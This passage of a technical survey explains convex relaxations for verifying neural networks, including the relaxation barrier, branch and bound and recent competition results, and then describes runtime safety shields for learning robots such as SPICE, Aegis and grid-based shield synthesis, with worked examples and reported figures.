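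A second stage then compares this result with a third input, x₃, in the same way. The true input to the second stage's ReLU lies between −1 and 1, but the checker has to allow for −1 to 1.5, so it draws a larger triangle. The upper limit for the largest of the three inputs is then 1.9. A fourth input raises it to about 2.24, although the true result is still at most 1. Each stage adds its own slack and widens the ranges that later stages start from.

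### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many relaxations, some of which looked very different. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) brought the layer-by-layer methods into one framework and showed that, for ReLU networks, none of them can give a better bound than the linear programme with a full triangle at every unstable unit. CROWN and similar methods use two lines for each ReLU instead of three, so they can compute a bound faster by substituting the lines backwards through the network instead of using a linear-programming solver.

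It was still unclear whether the fast methods lost much precision by discarding part of the triangle. If they did, better solvers might remove most false rejections. To find out, Salman and colleagues computed the tightest bounds the triangle allows. This requires solving two linear programmes for nearly every unit, to find its lowest and highest input, before the final check. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

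One experiment bounded the size of the smallest harmful perturbation for ten images from each dataset, using an attack for the upper bound and the relaxation for the lower bound. On MNIST, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with a relaxation. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times for all networks. These ratios may overstate how loose the relaxation is, because the attack can miss the smallest harmful perturbation.

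Another experiment included an exact solver, with a one-hour limit, so it gives a better measure of false rejections. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. "Not broken" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which neither the attack nor the exact solver found a harmful change. The other columns give certified accuracy.

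| Training | Radius | Not broken | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.84% | 86.52% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.57% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 83.75% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| With a relaxation | 0.1 | 85.55% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound falsely rejected at least 27% of the images, which the exact solver proved robust. The figure could be as high as 45%, because the solver ran out of time on some images. The full triangle proved only about 10 percentage points more images robust than the fast bound did. For the network trained with a relaxation, the solver settled every image and showed that the triangle falsely rejected exactly 2.8% of them.

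Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle is the best convex shape for a single ReLU, but combining the best shape for each ReLU does not give the best shape for the whole network. In the two-input example, when x₂ = 1, x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive, so the ReLU must return 0. The triangle still allows positive outputs because it covers every input from −1 to 1, whatever the value of x₂.

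### Relaxing more of the network at once

One way past the barrier is to relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues found the smallest convex shape that contains this combination when each input to the sum has its own known range. In the two-input example, this shape replaces the triangle's upper limit on the ReLU's output y with two limits, y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂. The triangle's limit, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of these, so the two limits together are always at least as tight. The network's output is x₂ + y, so the second limit caps it at 1, its true maximum.

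A unit with 20 inputs can have up to about 1.8 million such inequalities, but a checker can add them only as they are needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gave a method that takes any proposed solution and finds an inequality it violates, if there is one, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The faster of their two algorithms certified more images than the best possible triangle bound, with a modest increase in computation.

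This relaxation still treats each unit's inputs as if they could vary independently. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose the joint outputs of several units in one convex shape. They reject fewer robust images but take much more computation.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even a perfect multi-neuron relaxation of every layer can fail. In their example, a layer has two units with outputs u₁ and u₂. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) can both occur, but both outputs can be positive only if their sum is at most 1. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur. Any convex shape containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the result is 0. A checker that encloses the layer's outputs in a convex shape therefore cannot prove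 that the network's output stays above 0.5. Larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not guarantee exact bounds either, even if the relaxation can treat 90% of a network's layers jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev showed that one can insert layers that copy their input between the two parts of the example, until the parts are too far apart to fit in the same group. The same argument works for any fixed fraction below 100%.

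### Which functions allow exact bounds

These failures concern particular networks, but a developer using the triangle relaxation cannot always avoid the slack by choosing a different network that computes the same function, once the function has two inputs. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a way that gives exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the largest value of max(x, y) on a box is simply the larger of the two upper limits. The theorem does not apply to the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, because that relaxation considers a unit's inputs separately rather than only their weighted sum.

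As with intervals, suitable networks can still make the error arbitrarily small, so the theorem doesn't explain a 27-point gap on a network not designed to be easy to check.

Multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for any continuous function made of flat pieces, if someone first rewrites the network that computes it. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove this by adding layers at the end that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. These layers leave the function unchanged and keep the relaxation within the true range. As they acknowledge, this is impractical, because anyone who knows the true minimum and maximum has already solved the verification problem. But the theorem shows that suitable networks exist, so training networks for multi-neuron bounds may be worth trying.

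### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes false rejections by splitting the problem. The checker computes a bound with a cheap relaxation. If the bound is not good enough, it picks an unstable ReLU and considers two cases, one where the unit's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The unit is linear in each case, so the checker no longer needs its triangle, and the ranges of other units often shrink too. The checker computes a new bound for each case and splits again where necessary. In the two-input example, one split is enough. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁, and otherwise it is x₂, so it cannot exceed 1.

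Branch and bound is complete because the relaxation is exact once no unstable units are left. The checker can usually stop much earlier, as soon as every case has a bound good enough to prove the specification. In the worst case, though, the number of cases still grows exponentially. Branch and bound therefore avoids false rejections by using more computing time, and if that time runs out, it can return "unknown" for a specification that the network satisfies.

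Better relaxations are still useful here because they reduce the number of splits. Mao, Zhang and Vechev compared branch and bound using the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation with branch and bound using a single-neuron relaxation, where both split until their bounds are certain to be exact. They proved that the multi-neuron version never needs more cases in the worst order of splitting, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Each case takes longer to bound, however, so the total time may not fall.

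### The state of practice in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, began in 2020. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported a fourth consecutive win for the team behind α,β-CROWN. The tool finished first again in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and in 2026. α,β-CROWN combines the methods described above. It computes CROWN's bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts the slope of each lower line to tighten them, and then splits the problem, adding further inequalities to rule out impossible combinations of units. For small networks it can also use an exact solver.

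α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems in the main track in 2026, but that figure depends on the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that whoever proposes a set of problems chooses its time limits, which can total at most six hours. A set of 100 problems can therefore allow 3.6 minutes for each.

In 2026 the organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. This effectively changed the specification, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. A counterexample must now meet the specification exactly before it can prove another tool wrong.

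Relaxations published in late 2026 show how much room for improvement remains outside the competition. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) compares three relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, at a radius of 0.1. The simplest is a linear programme based on the triangle relaxation. The most precise is a semidefinite programme, which keeps a table of the products of every pair of inputs and units, about 1.65 million entries for this small network. The paper's own method, a second-order cone programme, lies between the two. It selects at most 32 products of different variables per hidden layer and requires each to be consistent with the squares of its two variables.

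| Method | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cone programme | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite programme | 86.15% | 329 minutes |
| Step-by-step combination | 86.15% | 45 minutes |

Attacks failed on 90% of the images, so at most about 4% of all the images were robust but not certified by the semidefinite programme. For the linear programme, that share was at least 74%. The difference is probably larger than usual on this network, because its developers trained it with a semidefinite method. The step-by-step combination starts with the fastest check for each wrong class and uses a slower one only if the class remains unresolved. It certified as many images as the semidefinite programme in about a seventh of the time, but still took 45 minutes per image.

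On larger networks with certified training, the cone programme did only slightly better than α,β-CROWN. For one MNIST network with 166,406 parameters, it certified 94.33% of 300 images and α,β-CROWN certified 93.67%, a difference of two images. Maleki and colleagues limited α,β-CROWN to 120 seconds per property and ran it on an older graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, so it might overtake the cone programme with more time or a better card.

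Larger gains are possible when the specification limits the overall size of a change rather than the change to each pixel. The allowed images then form a ball instead of a box. A box that encloses this ball also includes many images that the specification doesn't allow. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the corners of the box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, uses ellipsoids instead, but a layer's weights usually tilt an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses the tilted ellipsoid in a larger upright one. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilt. The exact condition for doing so requires a large semidefinite programme, so the paper replaces it with a stricter condition that needs only weighted sums of a matrix's entries.

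The table compares verified accuracy on three networks. The attack column shows the highest score any sound method could reach, and "splitting" means branch and bound with a 150-second limit.

| Network and radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN with splitting | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
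| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

Branch and bound cannot make up for a loose relaxation within a realistic time limit. On the CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, verified 12.5% of images at an average of 122 seconds each, whereas the new method verified 39.5% at 25 seconds each without splitting.

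All these networks are small by current standards. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of full semidefinite relaxations at about 10,000 units. CROWN and its relatives can produce bounds for networks with millions, but at that size the bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful. Many large models also use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU in GPT-2, and researchers used to design a relaxation for each one by hand. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Its method chooses a slope for a straight line and shifts the line until it lies entirely above or below the function. It then adjusts the slope to improve the final bound. The method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier ones.

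### What to do with an "unknown" verdict

After an "unknown" verdict, the user has several options. The one that takes the least computation is to look for a counterexample, which would prove that the network violates the specification. NNV, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, does this before attempting a proof. If it finds no counterexample, it uses a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible.

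More computing time helps if only a few cases remain, but memory can run out first. When Maleki and colleagues tested two MNIST networks at a radius of 0.15, larger than the 0.1 used in training, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. Their cone programme finished but certified only about 8% of the images, although attacks had failed on about a third. Trying a different tool may be a better use of time. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading tools complement one another. In one category of the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. The user has to install and run both, and check that each is sound for the network.

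A user can also weaken the specification by reducing the radius, so that the proof covers only smaller changes to the input. For the ordinary MNIST network tested by Salman and colleagues, reducing the radius from 0.05 to 0.02 raised the share of images certified by the best triangle bound from 2% to 74%. The smaller radius is reasonable if changes above 0.02 are not a realistic danger. If the user picks it only because the check succeeds there, the specification no longer describes what safety requires. For large networks, NNV offers a different compromise, a statistical method that gives a guarantee with a stated probability instead of a proof.

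If retraining is possible, it can remove most of the false rejections, as the results for the network trained with a relaxation show. That network's standard accuracy was 95.9%, about two points lower than the ordinary network's.

Finally, where nobody requires a proof, the user can deploy the network without one. A high rate of false rejections may therefore lead developers not to verify their networks at all.

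## Keeping a learning robot within one safe region at a time

Verifying a network is of limited use while a robot is still learning, because its controller keeps changing and a proof about one version does not cover the next. A shield avoids this problem by checking actions instead of the controller, but it must finish each check before the robot moves and consider where the action could lead several steps later.

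*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a shield of this kind called SPICE. It protects a robot during reinforcement learning, in which a controller, or policy, tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. SPICE strengthens the safety specification by assuming the worst possible error in a simplified model of the robot and by requiring the robot to stay inside one safe region for the whole horizon, even where crossing into another would be safe.

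### From a learned model to a permitted action

SPICE starts without any description of how the robot moves. In the first round of training, an untrained policy acts without a shield, and SPICE uses the recorded results to fit a model that predicts the robot's next state (a list of numbers such as positions and velocities) from its current state and action. In later rounds, the policy acts under the shield, and SPICE uses the new results to improve the model. The policy also trains on episodes simulated with the model, 70 for every 10 real ones in the experiments.

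The learned model is too complicated for the shield to reason about directly. At each decision, SPICE therefore replaces it with a linear approximation around the current state and the proposed action:

next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ.

Here x is the state, u is the action, A and B are matrices, and c is a list of constants. Δ is an unknown error whose entries each lie between −ε and ε. SPICE chooses ε so that, with high probability, the range of outputs this error allows contains what the learned model would predict nearby.

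The shield then computes a weakest precondition, an idea that Edsger Dijkstra described for computer programs in 1976. The weakest precondition of a requirement is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees the output will meet the requirement. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. The condition x > 5 would also guarantee a positive result, but it would needlessly exclude many inputs.

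SPICE treats the linear model as the program. It starts with the requirement that every state up to the horizon be safe and works backwards, repeatedly replacing the last remaining state with its formula in terms of the previous state and action. At each step, it sets the error to its worst value, which is ε if the error's coefficient is positive and −ε if it is negative. Interval bounds use the same worst-case arithmetic. The final requirement contains only the current state, which the robot knows, and the planned actions.

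Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must keep its speed at or below 1. A time step lasts 0.1, so an acceleration of a adds 0.1a to the speed, with an error of up to 0.01 either way. The car is moving at 0.9 and the horizon is two steps. Working backwards gives two conditions on the accelerations a₀ and a₁:

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1.

These simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 1. The shield chooses the permitted plan whose first action is closest to 1. If the car cannot brake, that first action is 0.8, the answer Anderson and colleagues give. If it can brake, the shield can allow 0.9 and plan to slow down in the next step. Without the error term, the shield could have accepted the proposed acceleration of 1.

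The shield finds the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic programme, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits. Standard solvers do this quickly. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, and the shield then repeats the calculation from the new state.

### One region for the whole plan

The car's safe speeds form a single convex region, but the safe space of a robot that has to move around obstacles is rarely that simple. SPICE represents this space as a union of polyhedra, which are convex regions with flat sides. A union of enough polyhedra can closely approximate almost any practical safe space.

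The exact specification requires the robot to be in at least one of N polyhedra at every step. The robot can move between polyhedra, so a plan of H steps can follow up to Nᴴ sequences of them, each with its own linear limits. With 4 polyhedra and 5 steps, there are 1,024 sequences, which is too many to check at every decision during training.

SPICE therefore requires the robot to be in the same polyhedron at every step. For two regions A and B and two steps, the exact condition is "(A or B at step 1) and (A or B at step 2)", while SPICE's stricter condition is "(A at both steps) or (B at both steps)". Any plan that meets the stricter condition also meets the exact one, so the shield stays sound with respect to its model. The number of cases falls from Nᴴ to N, or from 1,024 to 4, and the shield solves one quadratic programme for each case.

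We can work out what this rules out for a robot that Anderson and colleagues use as an example. The robot moves in a plane and is safe wherever x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. In each time step of 0.1, its position changes by 0.1 times its velocity, and its velocity changes by 0.1 times its acceleration. An acceleration chosen now therefore affects the position only from the second step on. The horizon is two steps, and the example has no error term.

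Suppose the robot is at (1.85, 0.91) with a velocity of (1, 0.7). If it does not accelerate, its next two positions are (1.95, 0.98) and (2.05, 1.05). The first is safe because y is at most 1, and the second because x is at least 2, but neither region contains both. The shield cannot use the region x ≥ 2, because the robot will be at x = 1.95 after one step whatever it does. To stay in the other region it needs

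0.91 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.01a ≤ 1,

where a is the vertical acceleration, so a must be −5 or below. If the robot's accelerations cannot exceed 4 in either direction, no action passes the check. The exact condition would permit every action the robot can take, because the second position stays at x ≥ 2 unless the horizontal acceleration is below −5.

The shield lets the robot reach this position. One step earlier, the robot was at (1.75, 0.84) with the same velocity, and its next two positions were (1.85, 0.91) and (1.95, 0.98). Both satisfy y ≤ 1, so the shield allowed the robot to continue.

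The specification checks positions only at the time steps, and the straight line from (1.95, 0.98) to (2.05, 1.05) briefly cuts through the unsafe corner. The false rejection does not depend on this crossing. If the robot starts 0.02 lower, at (1.85, 0.89), its whole path is safe, but the shield still allows only vertical accelerations of −3 or below.

### Do overlapping regions restore the lost paths?

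Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the single-region condition rules out some safe plans, but argue that overlapping regions reduce the loss. The shield replans at every step, so the robot can stay in one region until it reaches the overlap and then switch to the other.

Two safe regions can overlap and still leave the shield with no action to choose. At the corner, the regions x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1 share a whole quadrant of the plane, but the robot must also be able to use that overlap within its acceleration limits. It has to remain able to keep its next H positions at y ≤ 1 until it can keep its next H positions at x ≥ 2. A robot heading diagonally for the corner may be climbing too fast to do this. A longer horizon would usually reveal the problem sooner, so the shield could slow the climb in time. The robot would then get round the corner, but by a slower route with a squarer turn instead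 of the diagonal one.

Some pairs of regions share only a boundary. For these, Anderson and colleagues propose adding a bridging polyhedron that overlaps both regions. They take the corners of the shared boundary and one interior point from each region, and form the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They state that this shape lies inside the two original regions, but whether it does depends on which interior points they choose.

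For example, suppose one region is a square room with x and y between 0 and 1, and the other is a hall with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 3. The two meet along x = 1, from y = 0 to y = 1. If the designer chooses the interior points (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the bridge is a small diamond inside the safe space. If the designer instead chooses (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 2.9), the bridge contains the point (0.9, 1.46), which is in neither region, so a shield that used this bridge would be unsound. The designer can always avoid this error by choosing points whose connecting line crosses the shared boundary. Even a correct bridge helps only if the robot can keep enough consecutive positions inside the bridge or the neighbouring regions.

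The argument is stronger for regions that barely touch, such as two squares that meet at one corner. Any path between them passes arbitrarily close to unsafe states, so the slightest error could cause a violation. A shield that allows for errors would have to block such a path anyway, so the single-region condition adds no further restriction there.

### Results on ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE with a horizon of five steps on ten simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control (acc), balancing a pendulum and steering around obstacles. They compared it with two other safe learning methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and CSC-MBPO. CPO adjusts the policy to limit how often it breaks the rules on average. CSC-MBPO trains a neural network to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a violation, and redraws actions until one looks safe. The original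 code for this approach was unavailable, so they built CSC-MBPO by changing only the shield in their own program. The table gives the number of safety violations during training.

| Task | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
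| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, SPICE reduced violations by 89% compared with CPO and by 73% compared with CSC-MBPO. These averages are geometric means of the ratios for each task, and they depend heavily on mountain-car and obstacle, where SPICE nearly eliminated violations. On the other six tasks that had any violations, the average reduction was 64% compared with CPO but only 8% compared with CSC-MBPO.

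SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. Anderson and colleagues suggest two reasons. The linear approximation can be inaccurate, and a five-step horizon may be too short to reveal a danger that a network trained to predict long-term consequences could detect.

The safety gains came with little loss of reward relative to the other methods, as SPICE earned close to what CPO did in most tasks and about as much as CSC-MBPO. This comparison does not show how much reward the robot loses because the specification was strengthened, since CPO and CSC-MBPO also restrict the robot and neither enforces the exact condition.

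No experiment isolates the effect of the single-region condition. The effect probably varies between tasks. For example, a speed limit on a road needs only one convex region, so the condition changes nothing. A direct test would compare SPICE with a version that considers every sequence of regions. For two regions and five steps, that version would solve at most 32 quadratic programmes per decision instead of 2, which might be too slow for routine training but should be feasible for an experiment.

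### When looking further ahead leaves no action

Anderson and colleagues repeated their experiments with several horizons and found that a longer horizon, which lets a shield detect dangers earlier, did not always improve safety. A one-step horizon was generally unsafe, because the robot could easily reach a state with no safe action left. Violations fell as the horizon grew on the obstacle task, but very long horizons increased them on several others, including acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d.

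This happens because the error term grows with every extra step, as the model's imprecision accumulates, until the limits contradict one another and no plan can satisfy them all. The shield is then infeasible, and SPICE switches to a simple backup controller, which cannot always guarantee safety.

This can happen even when the robot is in no danger. Suppose a car has to keep its speed between 0.95 and 1.05, again with an error of up to 0.01 in each step. SPICE searches for one fixed sequence of accelerations that works whatever errors occur, so after k steps it must leave a margin of 0.01k on both sides. The margins fill the permitted range at five steps, and no sequence passes at six. Yet a car that measures its speed at every step and corrects it could stay within 0.01 of its target indefinitely.

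The proof of SPICE's safety theorem assumes that some plan passes the check at every step, so the theorem does not cover the case where the shield becomes infeasible. Under that assumption, if the model's error exceeds ε with probability at most δ in any step, the robot is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 1% and five steps, that is about 95%.

On these tasks, a stricter check gave less protection than a looser one. When the check became too strict, the design itself sent the robot outside it, without anyone bypassing the shield. Anderson and colleagues used a horizon of five for every task, which gave good safety on most of them without interfering with training. They note that choosing a horizon for each task could improve the results.

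### Other methods that need convex sets

SPICE at least accepts a safe space made of several regions. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces Aegis as a faster kind of shield, but it requires the safe space to be a single convex region. Aegis is a few lines of code. For a pendulum that must stay within 30 degrees of upright, it computes a safe command, K = −1.91η + 0.99ω, from the angle η and the angular velocity ω. If the neural policy's command differs from K by more than 0.22, Aegis uses K instead.

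Aegis proves that the rule for K is safe by solving linear programmes, so the safe states must form one convex region. VRL, the earlier method it aims to improve on, has the same limitation. Shi and colleagues reply that many practical limits, such as those on speed, acceleration or joint angle, are convex. That is reasonable for a pendulum, but a robot that has to go around an obstacle needs a different method or a much smaller safe region.

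Both shields prevented every violation in 1,000 runs on each of eight simulated systems. Aegis intervened 313 times per system on average, compared with 473 for VRL, and a larger share of its interventions prevented a real violation. However, Aegis's safety depends partly on testing, because the proof covers only the rule for K. Aegis chooses the threshold, 0.22 in the pendulum example, by running simulations and counting violations and unnecessary interventions.

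The number of interventions can also be a poor guide to lost performance. Aegis intervened less than once in every three runs on average, yet the systems' settling time rose from 13.3 steps to 23.6, close to the 25.1 steps the linear rule took on its own. Shi and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between safety and stability but do not explain how so few interventions could remove most of the neural policy's advantage.

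Other methods require the set of allowed actions to be convex. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) restricts a learning agent to a convex set of actions that can change with the state. The agent loses some safe actions whenever it could pass an obstacle on either side, because a convex set that contains a safe move to the left and a safe move to the right also contains their average, which may cause a collision.

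In one task from Stolz and colleagues, the agent has to get past a circular obstacle. They draw a line that touches the circle at the point nearest the agent, and forbid every move that crosses it. If the agent is at (0, 0) and the obstacle has its centre at (1.5, 0) and a radius of 1, the line is x = 0.5. This rule forbids a straight move to (0.7, 0.9), which would stay clear of the obstacle but crosses the line. The agent has to go around in smaller steps, with a new line each time.

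The choice of convex shape also affects whether a safe set can be found. In a simulated quadrotor with two rotors, the difference between the thrusts turns the aircraft and their sum lifts it. A separate interval for each thrust cannot represent well how the two thrusts work together, and the search for a safe set of intervals often failed. Stolz and colleagues instead used zonotopes, which are convex shapes built by adding line segments. A zonotope can cover a diagonal band of safe thrusts that a box aligned with the axes would mostly miss.

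The loss can be small when the true limit is convex. Stolz and colleagues limited the combined power of six joints in a simulated walking robot, which confines the actions to a ball, and approximated the ball from inside with a zonotope. Their best method reached an average return of 1,942. Ordinary training without the limit reached 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions respected the limit. The difference of about 11% includes the return lost to the limit itself, and it is small compared with the variation between runs.

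On the obstacle task, every masked agent earned a higher return than the unrestricted agent, which sometimes collided. Restricting the actions cannot raise the best achievable return, but it can help an agent with limited training find a good policy sooner.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) require all the sets in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* to be closed and convex so that the calculations stay tractable. They prove that if the safe states form a zonotope and the shield uses a linear model with bounded error, the safe actions form a convex set. A quadratic programme can then find the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as in SPICE.

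This kind of replacement can interfere with learning because every proposal that lies straight out from the same boundary point leads to the same safe action. If the agent changes its proposal along that line, its reward stays the same, so it can't tell which way to adjust and may stay stuck. Walter and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the proposed action and the safe one, which draws the agent back towards the safe set. They also test a method from Stolz and colleagues that shrinks all actions towards the centre of the safe set. This preserves information about the proposal, but it also alters actions that were already safe.

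### Checking a single backup plan

A shield that checks only one plan does not need a convex safe space. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes such a shield. It starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took that action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps.

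The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. For every step, the shield computes an ellipsoid that should contain the robot's state with high probability. All the ellipsoids must lie in the safe space, and the last one must also lie in the invariant set. Since there is only one plan, the shield can check each ellipsoid separately, and different ellipsoids can lie in different safe regions. The number of checks therefore grows linearly with the length of the plan rather than exponentially.

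If the plan fails, the backup controller takes over, as in SPICE, but here the handover preserves the guarantee. The robot starts in the invariant set, and the shield accepts only actions from which the robot can return there with high probability. The guarantee depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, and Goodall reports some violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated.

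The shield rejects any action from which this controller could not recover, even if a better one could. Goodall tested it on two navigation tasks with non-convex constraints, obstacle3 and obstacle4. After training, the shielded agent was always safe and earned average returns of 4.69 and 15.5. PPO-Lag, a method that only penalises violations during training, earned 33.4 on both, but was safe 15% of the time on obstacle3 and never on obstacle4. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the shield, because the unsafe agent may have taken routes that no safe agent could use. On a simpler task with one obstacle, where PPO-Lag was also always safe, the two returns were close, at 32.2 and 32.9.

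The learning agent never controlled Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward without falling. The shield looked 100 steps ahead and intervened at all 1,000 steps of an episode, and the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of the invariant set, which is hard to enlarge for a robot with such complicated movements. The method represents this set as a convex region around a single balance point. The robot may cross a non-convex safe space, but every plan has to end in that region.

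## Shields computed on a grid, and shields with a risk threshold

The shields in the previous section repeat their calculations before every move. A designer can do most of this work in advance by dividing the possible states into a grid of cells and working out which actions are safe in each cell. While the robot runs, the shield only has to look up the current cell. The safe region can have any shape, and the guarantee has no time limit.

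The strengthened specification requires an action to be safe from every state in the cell, even though the robot is in only one of them. The larger the cells, the more safe behaviour this rules out.

### Marking cells until nothing changes

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts by marking every cell that contains an unsafe state. A program then marks any other cell where every action might lead from some state in the cell to a marked cell. Each new mark can mean that other cells must be marked, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes, which is called a fixed point. In each unmarked cell, the shield allows every action that can lead only to other unmarked cells. Every unmarked cell has at least one such action, so this shield cannot run out of allowed actions as SPICE can.

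On a coarse grid, however, every cell may end up marked as unsafe. In one example from Brorholt and colleagues, an object circles a round obstacle at the centre of a square region. Its distance from the centre never changes, so if it starts clear of the obstacle, it stays clear. The square is four units wide and the cells are one unit wide. Some states near the obstacle lead to a cell that overlaps it, so the program marks their cells as unsafe. It then marks the cells with states that lead to those cells, and continues until all 16 are marked.

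### A ball that must keep bouncing

A bouncing ball shows how much computation a finer grid can take. The ball loses a random amount of speed whenever it hits the ground. Every tenth of a second, a player can try to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The specification is that the ball must never come to rest. Each hit is penalised, so a good player hits the ball as rarely as the specification allows.

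Suppose the grid divides height into steps of 1 metre and velocity into steps of 1 metre per second. A ball at 5.05 metres, falling at 0.5 metres per second, will be at 4.95 metres a tenth of a second later, falling at about 1.5 metres per second. This puts it in the cell for heights of 4 to 5 metres and falling speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second. The program treats all states in this cell alike, so it must allow for a ball at 4 metres falling at only 1 metre per second. Such a ball has about 20% less energy than the real one, which has lost none. These errors add up over many steps, and a ball with plenty of energy can appear to be in danger of stopping.

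Brorholt and colleagues needed 520,000 cells to get a usable shield for this ball. For each cell and action, the program must also compute which cells the ball might reach next. They report that an analysis guaranteed to find all of these cells took 41 hours, while a sampling-based approach took 19 minutes.

Sampling simulates the ball from a limited number of points in each cell and records where it lands. *UPPAAL COSHY*, a paper by Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), presents a tool that automates this method. For the ball, the tool simulates each action from nine points per cell, combining three heights with three velocities. Sampling saves computing time but is not sound, because the shield may allow an unsafe action if the simulations miss a cell that the ball can reach. Brorholt and colleagues tested a controller under the shield in 10,000 runs of 120 seconds each, and the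 ball never stopped. With 99% confidence, this puts the chance of failure at no more than 0.053% per run.

The edge of the grid can also cause false rejections. The grid must be finite, but it is hard to predict how fast or how high the ball might go. If the designer treats everything outside the grid as unsafe, the shield prevents the player from hitting a ball that is already moving fast, even though such a ball is not about to stop. The designer can avoid this by treating everything outside the grid as safe, but the shield's guarantee then depends on that assumption.

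### Describing the ball by its energy

A different description of the same ball makes a much smaller grid sufficient. For each kilogram of mass, the ball's energy is

E = 9.81p + v²/2,

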